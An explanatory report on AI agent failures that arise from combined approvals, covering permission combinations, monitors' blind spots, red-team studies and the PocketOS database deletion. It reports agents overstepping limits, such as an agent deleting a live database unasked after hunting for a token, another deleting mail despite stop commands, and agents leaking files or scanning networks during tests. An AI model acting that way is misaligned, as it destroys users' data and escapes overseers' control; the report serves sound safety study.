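# AI agent deployments that fail when no single person erred

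## What it means for a deployment to fail without an individual error

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment system. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, process orders and test the security of computer networks. Agents sometimes delete records, leak files or break into systems that nobody meant them to enter. Investigators can often trace the damage to one person's mistake. In other cases, everyone involved made decisions that looked acceptable at the time, and the harm came from how those decisions combined. Accident researchers have argued for decades about such failures in power stations and aircraft, using terms such as normal accidents (small failures that interact in ways nobody foresaw) and drift (a gradual move towards danger through steps that each seem reasonable).

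### Agents, deployments and the people who decide

There is no settled boundary between ordinary software and an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, sets four conditions. An agent must work with little human oversight, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls without help), change things in the world as well as talk about them, and handle loosely worded instructions across a range of tasks. It combines a central language model with written instructions, stored memory and tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, also separates the range of actions open to an agent from its freedom to decide when and how to act. One person may well set the range of actions and another the degree of freedom.

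A deployment is the agent together with its tools, credentials, rules, human supervisors and outside services, whether in commercial use, internal use or testing. The same model can be harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another. For example, a model that has permission only to read a database can misreport its contents, but it can erase them if it also has permission to write.

Up to six parties make decisions in a deployment:

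- The model developer trains the language model and shapes how it responds to instructions, including hostile ones.
- The tool vendor supplies the software through which the agent acts, or the platform on which a customer assembles one.
- The deploying company picks the task, grants the permissions and decides which actions need human approval.
- The operator gives the agent its instructions and watches over it from day to day.
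- The infrastructure provider runs the servers and networks underneath.
- The outside tester examines or attacks the agent, often in an environment that the tester built.

In practice, these roles don't always divide as neatly as the list suggests. OpenAI supplies both the model and the product in ChatGPT Agent, whereas HubSpot, a business software company, sells an agent builder that runs on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the set-up to the customer. Regulators also define the roles differently. The EU AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers, and a person who uses AI privately counts as neither. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied those definitions to thousands of incidents and found that a public database had listed the hackers who exploited a Meta system as its "deployers", alongside Meta. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates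 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's updated guidance now distinguishes platform providers from system providers and app developers. The deploying company also divides the work internally. In IMDA's illustration, executives define the permitted uses and the limits on data, product teams build and test, and security staff set the baseline protections.

Each of these people sees only part of the deployment. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent made with HubSpot's builder as a "joint product": the platform cannot anticipate every way customers will use it, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) extends the point to the whole supply chain, in which no single actor has a complete picture.

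Most sign-offs in a deployment are partial approvals, given by someone who sees only part of what the agent will be able to do. For example, one manager might let an agent read incoming e-mail while another lets it send files to outside addresses. Each permission is ordinary, but together they may allow a stranger to e-mail the agent an instruction to send out the company's files. A single person can also give partial approvals one after another. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a hypothetical record of forty-seven approvals from one user that doesn't show where the forty-seven steps lead.

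### Judging a decision by what the person knew

Here, an error is a decision that fell short of what the person was required to do, or of what a careful person would have done, given the information available at the time. A decision that met both standards is not an error, even if the result was bad.

Under a well-known formula in American negligence law, a defendant should have taken a precaution if its burden B was smaller than P × L, the probability of the injury multiplied by the size of the loss. The judge or jury has to use the probability as it looked beforehand. That probability looks lower to everyone when each person approves only part of the agent's access. The manager who allowed the agent to read e-mail, and knew nothing of the other permission, had little reason to expect a leak. But asking a colleague what else the agent can reach takes only a few minutes, so skipping that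 precaution can be unreasonable even if the probability of a leak seems small. Whether the manager was negligent therefore also depends on whether they should have found out about the other permission.

Hindsight bias makes all of this hard to judge fairly, because people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. In the classic 1975 experiment, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), students read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how probable each of four endings had been. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those whose text had one extra sentence reporting a British victory gave it 57.2%. Among students told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won, the average estimate for that ending was 38.4%, compared with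 21.3% among those not told the ending. In all 24 such comparisons, across four events, students rated the reported ending as likelier when they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The students also weighed the evidence differently. One line in the account said that British officers had learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, an unremarkable permission can seem more relevant once everyone knows that the agent used it to wipe a server.

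Attempts to replicate the hindsight effect have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures. A different experiment bears more directly on fault. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. Hiring an operator for the winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. Some participants heard this as a planning hearing, and 24% of them (6 of 25) wanted to hire the operator. The rest heard it as a trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery, and 57% of them (29 of 51) held that the city should have hired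 one.

About half of the trial participants also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no measurable difference (56% against 58%). The sample was small, and a trial may invite blame in a way that a hearing does not. Kamin and Rachlinski also caution that the people in the hearing could have been the ones who got it wrong, because people easily dismiss a flood that has never happened. Correcting for hindsight therefore does not make the original decision a good one.

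People also judge a decision itself to be worse when it ends badly. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 study with medical scenarios, found this outcome bias even among participants who agreed that the outcome should not count.

### Three things that "no one erred" can mean

The phrase covers three separate claims, and a person can defend one of them while another is false.

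1. *No one broke a rule.* A manager lets an agent close customer accounts, which no policy forbids, the day after watching it close the wrong one. The manager broke no rule and acted unreasonably.
2. *No one acted unreasonably on what they knew.* An engineer skips a compulsory second signature at three in the morning to shut down an agent that is sending customers each other's bills, and the shutdown loses some orders. The engineer acted reasonably and broke a rule.
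3. *No one's decision was enough to cause the harm.* One employee leaves a password in a public file, another switches off the check that would have made the password useless, and an agent gets in. Neither lapse was enough, and both were careless.

These three tests of fault are not equally demanding. The rule test is easy to pass where there are few rules, so knowing that everyone followed policy means little without knowing what the policy covered. Staufer and colleagues found no documented safety framework for 10 of the 30 agents they studied and no documented guardrails for 9. They looked only at public material, so some of those companies may have had internal rules.

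A decision can be treated as sufficient for a harm if the harm would still have followed had everyone else decided as their colleagues could fairly expect. The test needs this assumption because no decision is enough entirely on its own. Even a command to delete everything needs a working server to carry it out. In the e-mail example, withdrawing either permission would have prevented the leak, so each manager's decision was necessary but neither was sufficient. "But for her, it would never have happened" is true of both managers, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Both decisions are contributing factors, which are conditions or decisions that helped to produce an incident whether or not anyone was at fault. Because most deployments have more than one safeguard, it will often be true that nobody's decision was enough, but this will often do little to excuse the people involved.

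The main remaining test is whether each person acted reasonably, and it is the test that hindsight distorts most. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recommends presuming at first that the people who run a system generally act in good faith and make the best judgements they can with the information they have. It also argues that disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not freak accidents, because the hazards were well known beforehand and organisations failed to act on them. These positions are compatible because people within an organisation can know of a hazard without the person who signs off on a decision knowing of it. At NASA and its contractors, for example, some people in scattered teams knew of the risk. The presumption of good faith no longer holds if the person who signed off also knew.

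### Clean cases and mixed ones

An incident has no individual error when every person involved passes all three tests. If an administrator posts the agent's master password on a public website and a thief uses it, the administrator has made a decisive mistake, and the usual search for a culprit works well enough. If five people each skip a check that their job required, no single mistake was enough to cause the failure, but all five people fail the other two tests. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) attributes harm without an individual error to the combined behaviour of components across many steps and several companies, which no audit of a single component can reconstruct.

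A clear example involves a chatbot model rather than an agent. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then began to flatter users absurdly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that several changes to training "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem in combination. This explanation fits the pattern of a failure without an individual error, but it is OpenAI's hypothesis about its own work and does not establish that everyone there was careful.

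Most published cases combine failures that no individual caused with more ordinary failings. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares three sets of incidents from 2026 in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In the OpenAI case, Raftari finds that controls could each look acceptable when reviewed separately, while their combination opened a path to the internet. In the Anthropic tests, a misconfigured third-party environment gave a supposedly offline exercise a live connection, which looks like somebody's mistake. At OpenAI, monitoring detected an agent scanning for open network ports on June 27, and the evaluation continued. Whether continuing was unreasonable depends on what the alert looked like to the people on duty.

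Each case therefore has to go through all three tests, one person at a time, and the answers will not always agree. Sometimes the test of reasonableness will give no answer, because it needs evidence of what people knew and companies seldom volunteer it. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved, and the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

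### Why "the agent erred" settles nothing about people

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Cognitive errors get the attention because they are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two groups.

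An agent can fail at its task, or do something its instructions forbade, without any person having erred. Whether a person erred depends on whether anyone had reason to expect the failure and a duty to guard against it. Huang recounts how a researcher at Meta gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent, access to her e-mail. She asked it to suggest what to delete and to do nothing until she said so. Its memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk and continued while she sent stop commands from her phone. The agent malfunctioned even though the researcher had told it clearly what she wanted. Whether the people who built the memory system were careless depends on what they knew about its tendency to lose instructions. A person can also err when the agent works correctly, as when a careless clerk gives an agent the wrong invoice and it pays the exact amount listed.

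In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone other than the owner asked it to. Although the agent did the deleting, the fault might still lie with the person who asked, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted command-line access, or the model provider whose training left it open to that kind of pressure.

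## How approvals that are safe separately become harmful together

An agent with permission to read a company's confidential files and permission to email outside addresses can send those files to anyone. Neither permission alone would let it leak them.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, uses the same pair of permissions to argue that such leaks result from what the agent is allowed to do as well as from weaknesses in the language model. A stranger may trick the model, but the trick can leak the files only if the agent has permission both to read and to send them.

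### Why safety does not add up

The safety of a combination can't be worked out from its parts, as its cost can. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) gives a short proof of this for skills, which are packaged abilities that users add to an agent. Let G(A) stand for everything an agent can do by arranging the capabilities in skill A, and G(A+B) for everything it can do with both A and B. G(A+B) includes all of G(A) and all of G(B), plus an extra part, E, made up of arrangements that draw on both skills. If the combination is safe, each skill must be safe too, because the combination includes everything that each skill allows. But when two safe skills make an unsafe combination, all of the danger lies in E, which a person who vets the skills one at a time never examines.

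The proof counts only abilities, which can only widen what an agent can do. It leaves out safeguards, which reduce the harm an agent can cause. An agent with permission to delete files is dangerous alone but much less dangerous alongside a good backup system, so a safe deployment can contain a part that is unsafe on its own. Judging the parts separately can therefore lead reviewers to approve a harmful combination or reject a safe one.

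*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) reduces the problem to three capabilities. Having both *a* and *b* unlocks *c*, which the company has forbidden. Neither an agent with only *a* nor one with only *b* can reach *c*, but the two working together can. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a telecoms company with separate customer-service agents for billing, service and payment. Each agent is safe alone, but the billing and payment agents together can reach a forbidden capability because each has one of the two capabilities it requires. Certifying each agent separately before release misses this problem, which can be found by examining the two agents' joint capabilities.

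According to *Safety is Non-Compositional*, a company that validates components one by one and then joins them has no formal guarantee that the whole is safe. Most pairs of permissions are harmless together, such as reading the weather forecast and booking meeting rooms, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many are harmful. But separate approvals are not enough to establish that the whole is safe, so someone also has to review the combinations.

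Checking each permission separately can miss harmful combinations. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples. If 20 managers each check only the permission they grant, even perfectly, they leave all 1,330 of these combinations unchecked. Adding one more permission creates 20 new pairs and 190 new triples.

Nobody has to review all of these combinations by hand. Muruaga works backwards from the outcomes a company wants to prevent, such as confidential data reaching outsiders, and lists the combinations each outcome would require. Across six test settings, three to nine pairs and at most eight longer sequences were enough. The list grows with the number of bad outcomes, not the number of tools, which keeps the task manageable. But someone has to foresee both the outcome and the routes to it. Finance departments know about duplicate payments, for example,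 but a few reasonable approvals can still let them through.

### One invoice paid twelve times

The following case is fictional, but the decisions in it are ordinary. A supplier bills a manufacturer £4,900 for maintenance, payable on receipt. The supplier's billing agent checks for payment every four hours and, if the money has not arrived, reissues the invoice under a new number. The supplier adopted this rule because its customers' systems sometimes lost an invoice and then rejected a copy with the same number.

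At the manufacturer, a payments agent confirms that each invoice comes from an approved supplier and fits within a standing order worth up to £100,000. It rejects any invoice number that it has already processed and queues the rest for payment. Three departments have each approved one change to its rules:

- Finance has waived human review of invoices below £5,000, because the reviews cost more in staff time than they saved.
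- Procurement has told the agent to accept re-issued invoices under new numbers. The agent used to reject them, and several small suppliers had gone unpaid after their original invoices went astray.
- Treasury has moved settlement from every hour to every 48 hours to save on bank charges.

The invoice arrives just after a settlement run, and the payments agent accepts it and puts it in the queue. Every four hours, the supplier's agent finds no payment and sends the bill again under a new number, and the payments agent accepts it. By hour 44 the queue contains twelve invoices for £4,900 each, and at hour 48 they all settle together. Both agents have followed their instructions exactly, but the manufacturer has paid £58,800 to clear a debt of £4,900, an excess of £53,900.

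Each department had a good reason for its change, but that reason held only while the other two left their rules alone. Finance reckoned that an unreviewed mistake could cost at most £5,000, but twelve together could cost more. Procurement assumed that a supplier re-issues an invoice because the original was lost. That was nearly always right under hourly settlement, since an invoice still unpaid after four hours had probably never arrived. Treasury assumed that paying two days later would not change the amount paid.

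Reversing any one of the three approvals prevents the loss:

| Approvals in force | What happens | Paid | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Twelve invoices settle together | £58,800 | £53,900 |
| All except finance's waiver | A reviewer passes the first invoice and stops the repeats | £4,900 | £0 |
| All except procurement's acceptance of re-issues | Only the original invoice enters the queue | £4,900 | £0 |
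| All except treasury's 48-hour cycle | The supplier receives payment within an hour and never re-issues | £4,900 | £0 |

The finance row depends on the reviewer recognising the repeats. The reviewer will probably do so when eleven more bills arrive for the same work, though a reviewer with a long queue might approve one or two.

In each row below the first, two of the three approvals remain in force, and every such pair is harmless. The loss occurs only when all three are in force, so someone who examined the approvals two at a time would have found nothing wrong.

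If treasury had compromised on daily settlement, six invoices would still have built up, and the excess would have been £24,500. An invoice that arrives less than four hours before a settlement run causes no loss, so a company that tested the new rules with a single invoice could easily have seen them work. If invoices arrive at random points in the 48-hour cycle, an average of 6.5 settle together and the average excess is £26,950.

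The failure also required the supplier's rule, because the manufacturer's agent would have rejected copies that kept the old number. The case therefore has at least four contributing factors, however one divides the responsibility.

### Why checking each request alone fails

Conventional access control checks whether an agent may perform a particular action on a particular resource. The result depends on the agent's role and the current rules, not on what the agent did earlier. In the case of the confidential files, the software checks whether the agent may open a file, and later whether it may write to an outside address, and allows both. In the invoice case, the software checks whether the supplier is on the approved list, whether the number is new and whether the amount is below £5,000. It gets the same correct results all twelve times. Stricter identity checks or greater accuracy would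 not change the outcome in either case, because every result was already correct.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, distinguish local violations from cumulative ones. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself, while a cumulative violation is visible only when someone relates the request to earlier steps. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but the file contains rows copied from the raw invoices in an earlier step.

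Some violations do not show up even in a complete record of the agent's actions. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that is allowed to tell colleagues when its user is free, but not to let the reasons for the user's busy periods affect what it offers. For example, the user might have the same free slots in two different weeks. In one week, an ordinary meeting fills Tuesday morning, and the assistant offers Tuesday afternoon. In the other, a confidential interview fills Tuesday morning, and the assistant offers Thursday. Both slots are free, and neither message mentions an interview. But the confidential information changed which slot the assistant offered, and someone who learned the pattern could use it to infer why the user was busy.

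The rule the assistant broke applies to pairs of runs. If the request and the free slots are the same in both, the disclosure must be the same. A single run can't break this rule because there is nothing to compare it with. Pandey and colleagues prove that any monitor that examines one run at a time must therefore either flag some innocent runs or miss every violation of this kind. Comparing runs helps, but language models also vary their answers at random, so a difference between two runs is only statistical evidence of a violation.

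The study also tested this with nine language models acting as judges. They approved nearly all the offending runs when they screened one action at a time, but flagged the problem when they saw the two runs side by side. None of the six commercial or research guardrails the study surveyed compares runs.

This impossibility result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Pandey and colleagues divide authorisation into five concerns, and a monitor can enforce four of them within a single run if it records enough. The leak of confidential files falls under one of these four. In a live test, an agent exceeded the user's consent through a combination of permitted steps in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only the user's intent made no measurable difference, while a guard that tracked the combination eliminated the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of violation in a separate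 offline audit, so a well-behaved model may avoid the problem on its own, but a company that relies on this is depending on the model's behaviour rather than on the authorisation check.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that when one agent carries out every piece of a dangerous task, its monitor has all the information it needs, though it may still fail to work out what the pieces add up to. When the pieces are split between several agents, each monitor sees only its own agent's part. A monitor with access to every agent would solve this, but the agents may belong to different companies.

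*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who can impose rules on them. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may share an environment under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet, where nobody has authority over all of them. The company that runs an agent has fewer of the useful controls in a shared environment than when one organisation governs all the agents, and fewer still on the open internet. The manufacturer in the invoice case can change its own three rules, but it cannot order the supplier to stop re-issuing invoices.

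### What a check on the whole sequence needs to know

The obvious remedy for a check that keeps no record of earlier actions is to add one. Muruaga built a check that records the types of action an agent has taken during a session and holds a list of prohibited pairs. If the agent has already read a confidential document, the check refuses a request to send external mail. It can also refuse longer sequences, which matters when data could leave by an indirect route on which no two steps are suspicious together. The check runs outside the model, so the model cannot edit the record.

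The check provably prevents every harmful outcome if each one requires at least one pair of actions from the list and the check handles requests one at a time. When the agent requests the later action in a pair, the earlier one is already on the record, so the check refuses. If the check handled both requests at once, it could approve both.

The check depends on the list being complete. Muruaga tested it on 544 data-theft cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents, assuming the model would comply with every attack. None of the thefts succeeded with the complete list, and 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing. The tests don't measure how often agents leak data in practice, but they show that overlooking a single combination can let many thefts succeed.

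The check can block legitimate work, because plenty of it involves reading something confidential and then writing to a customer. Across 949 test cases, the share of user tasks that the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve exceptions. The check therefore also needs information about the task, so that it can allow a combination that the user asked for. It keeps no record between sessions, so if the agent reads the file in one session and sends the mail in the next, the check does not connect the two.

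A list of action types would not have helped the manufacturer. Its payments agent only accepts and pays invoices, and paying two invoices from the same supplier is normal business. The check would have needed a record that twelve different invoice numbers referred to one debt. Hossain and colleagues use a technique called lineage tracking that could supply this information. Whenever an agent creates a file, their monitor records everything the agent read to make it, so a report built from raw invoice rows stays linked to those rows wherever it goes. A payments system could do the same for invoices. Each re-issued invoice would be linked to the original bill, and the check would stop any payment that took the total for that bill above £4,900. This would work only if both companies' records preserved the link.

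A check also needs a way to handle missing history. The monitor in Hossain and colleagues' study returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown, which means that part of the history is missing. Its cautious setting blocks unknown actions as well as violations. In their tests, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

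People who approve an agent's requests need to see its earlier steps as much as software does. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse twelve agent requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays. Those who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43.3% when the display added the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also added the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth display contained the same facts as the log but linked them into a statement of what the action would do, and its users approved 24.2%.

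It is uncertain whether the links help. After adjustment, people did 7.9 points better with the linked display than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The evidence that seeing the history at all helps seems stronger, although each group had only 20 people. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the log and the linked display each led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

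### Failures of one agent and failures of interaction

Red teams are researchers who attack or stress a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Several red-team studies of agents appeared in 2026, and their headline figures are easy to mix up. Only some of the failures they report arose from interaction between approvals. In many others, one agent misused one permission, which would have happened whatever else the company had approved.

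In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer for a user who means no harm. They started with 66 ordinary tasks and generated 361 variations, each pairing a slightly reworded instruction with a plausible way for the task to go wrong. Software then ran each instruction and, if nothing bad happened, reworded it again, up to ten times, keeping it realistic and harmless in intent. In one example, an agent that was supposed to create a single restricted account turned on password logins for the entire machine.

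Claude 4.5 Haiku did something harmful in up to 72.5% of the variations on operating-system tasks and 60.8% of those involving several applications. For OpenAI's Operator, the figures were 81.6% and 67.8%. These results cover only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. The software kept searching until it found a failure or ran out of attempts, so the figures are not the odds of harm in everyday use. The automatic grading also overcounted harm. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the harmful cases they checked, and in one set of severe scenarios for Claude 4.5 Opus, the success rate for eliciting harm fell from 93.3% to 56.7% after human review.

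The failures occurred in more than one model. Jones and colleagues gave seven other agents 117 instructions that people had verified as harmless and effective, three times each. Between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions caused harm at least once, depending on the agent.

These failures all involve a single agent, but they still matter for approvals. The argument about combinations assumed that each permission was safe on its own, and a manager who approves access to system settings may be wrong even about that.

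Approvers also tend to assume that an agent will use a permission only for its stated purpose. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, using 286 tasks developed from 44 documented incidents. They deliberately left unauthorised actions technically possible. In one task, the user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posted sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. Across 6,864 runs, agents went beyond what the user had authorised 19.2% of the time. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

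In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Asking may help, or the agents that ask may be more careful anyway. These are again failures of one agent, but they affect how a company should count combinations. If a manager grants permission to delete files "only for tidying up drafts", the company should count every combination that the software allows, even if the manager intended fewer.

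*Agents of Chaos* contains failures of both kinds. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing six agents that ran continuously on their own virtual machines, with e-mail accounts, a shared chat server and almost no limits on their tools. Most of the eleven main cases involve one agent and one person, such as the case in which an agent gave 124 e-mail records to someone who was not its owner.

In the clearest failure of interaction, a researcher told two agents to act as relays, each replying to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. Either instruction alone is harmless, because an agent that only answers messages stops when the messages stop. With both in place, every reply prompted another, so the exchange had no stopping point. It lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. The agents also designed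 a coordination protocol, and one of them scheduled a permanent job to check for new messages. The direct cost was small, since 60,000 tokens is about the length of a short novel. The invoice case has the same structure, but each message in it is a bill.

The researcher was trying to create a loop, so this was not an accident in which nobody erred. It also took several attempts. In one earlier attempt, an agent checked its files for changes, found them stable after about three minutes and stopped. In another, a conversation between the agents ended by itself after six minutes. The team tried to produce a loop because they thought they had already seen one happen by accident, when the alarmed owner shut an agent down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages, which shows that even people watching closely can mistake a human contribution for an interaction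 between machines.

Other cases in *Agents of Chaos* show agents passing problems to one another. One agent, without being asked, shared a document containing an outsider's instructions with another agent. Two agents correctly rejected an impostor's e-mail claiming that their owner's accounts had been stolen, but both confirmed the owner's identity through the chat account that was supposedly stolen, so the second agent's agreement added little assurance. At other times, interaction helped. When one agent refused a researcher's request and another complied, the first warned the second, and they agreed on a more cautious policy. The study also describes five cases in which the agents resisted what the researchers tried. It aimed to show that such failures exist and does not estimate how common they are.

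*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured one form of interaction on a much larger scale. In each of its 1,890 tasks, a lead agent delegated work to sub-agents and decided whose response to act on. The researchers gave one of the four available sub-agents a risky goal and kept the other three loyal to the user, so that good advice was possible. They tested 16 combinations of lead model and surrounding software and collected 27,826 valid runs.

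When the lead agent consulted all four sub-agents and one of them recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but prevailed in only 25.0%. Even when another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the lead agent acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average, and in at least 48.0% in every system. The dangerous advice was one agent's failure, but the interaction also failed, because good advice reached the lead agent and had little effect. The researchers planted the dangerous advice, so these percentages do not show how often real sub-agents give bad advice.

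Part of the explanation is that the software gives the lead agent labels showing which model family each sub-agent belongs to. When Mao and colleagues reversed those labels, the share of tasks in which the lead agent obtained the risky response rose from 25.9% to 74.6%. In the examples they describe in detail, the mix of models behind the labels also changes, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

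Requiring the lead agent to consult all four sub-agents cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%. The risk also spread in fewer tasks, but that share fell by only about five percentage points. The extra responses added evidence both for and against the risky advice. Systems could also make bad decisions that did not show in the final result. Under one of the three software packages, the two systems built on Kimi models left the least harm, yet they followed contradicted advice in 92.0% and 100.0% of cases.

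When all four sub-agents had responded and the lead agent corrected course before the first action, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when the correction came after the first action. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

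## Human sign-off and blame in two commercial failures

Stopping a dangerous action is easier than repairing the damage, so companies often ask a person to approve an agent's actions in advance. In December 2025 and April 2026, two commercial coding agents deleted live systems with less human review than their users later thought necessary. People then disagreed about whether to blame the agents, the people operating them or the companies that supplied the tools.

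### The PocketOS deletion, decision by decision

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting provider. Most of what is known comes from the account by the company's founder, Jer Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

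Crane had earlier created a token, a string of characters that lets software log in to an account, so that he could add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. The token had authority over the whole Railway account, including the power to delete stored data. Crane says that nothing warned him of this and that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Railway disputes the second claim. In the company's own write-up, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. But he concedes that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

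Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens work in fewer places, but Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that log in on a user's behalf. Changing the web address of a live service presumably requires access to the live environment. Even the narrowest token that could do Crane's job might therefore have been able to delete live data.

The token was in a file on a PocketOS machine, where the coding agent could read it. Crane says the file had nothing to do with the agent's task and that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Information Age reported that when critics said he had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it."

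Railway's API, the interface through which other software sends it commands, carried out a deletion command with a valid token immediately, without requiring confirmation or offering a way to undo it. The dashboard that people use had a 48-hour grace period for the same action, as also explained in a reply to sungkhum in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Customers had long used the API for automated scripts, which do the same thing every time, whereas an agent decides on its commands as it works.

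PocketOS's backups were in the same volume, or storage area, as the data they copied. Railway's *Backups* documentation includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane said he hadn't known this. The most recent other copy he could find was three months old.

These decisions led to a deletion only when the agent acted. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine job in staging, a separate testing environment, when it found a mismatched credential. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, looked for a token that would let it do so, and sent the command.

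On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Railway recovered the data from its off-site disaster backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). The loss therefore lasted a weekend, but for most of that time Crane had good reason to think it was permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour grace period to deletions through the API.

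### What rests on the founder's word

Railway confirms that the command came from an agent, that the token was stored on the user's machine and gave access to the entire account, and that the deletion took effect immediately. Crane is the main source for what happened on his machine beforehand, including the testing task, the mismatched credential, the agent's search for a token and the safety rules it had received.

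Crane has since shown some of the evidence. In ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, an interviewer describes him opening on camera the rules file, the file that held the token, and the log of the agent's session. This makes his account more credible, but ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial reason to blame missing controls. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

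The agent's own explanation is the best-known evidence, and also the weakest. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the testing environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession and presents it as the agent "on the record".

A language model writes text that fits the conversation so far. If the conversation contains a list of rules, a disastrous command and a demand for an explanation, the model is likely to reply with an apology that lists the broken rules, whatever led to the command. ServiceNow's interviewer asked Crane whether the confession came from the original session or a fresh one. In a fresh session, the model would have been interpreting a log from another session. Even in the original session, the model wrote the explanation after the deletion,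 and nothing guarantees that it describes the process that led to it.

The confession also stretches one of the rules. As quoted, the rule forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, but the confession treats it as a violation because it is far worse than the examples in the rule. That is a sensible reading, but it doesn't show that the agent considered the rule before acting and ignored it.

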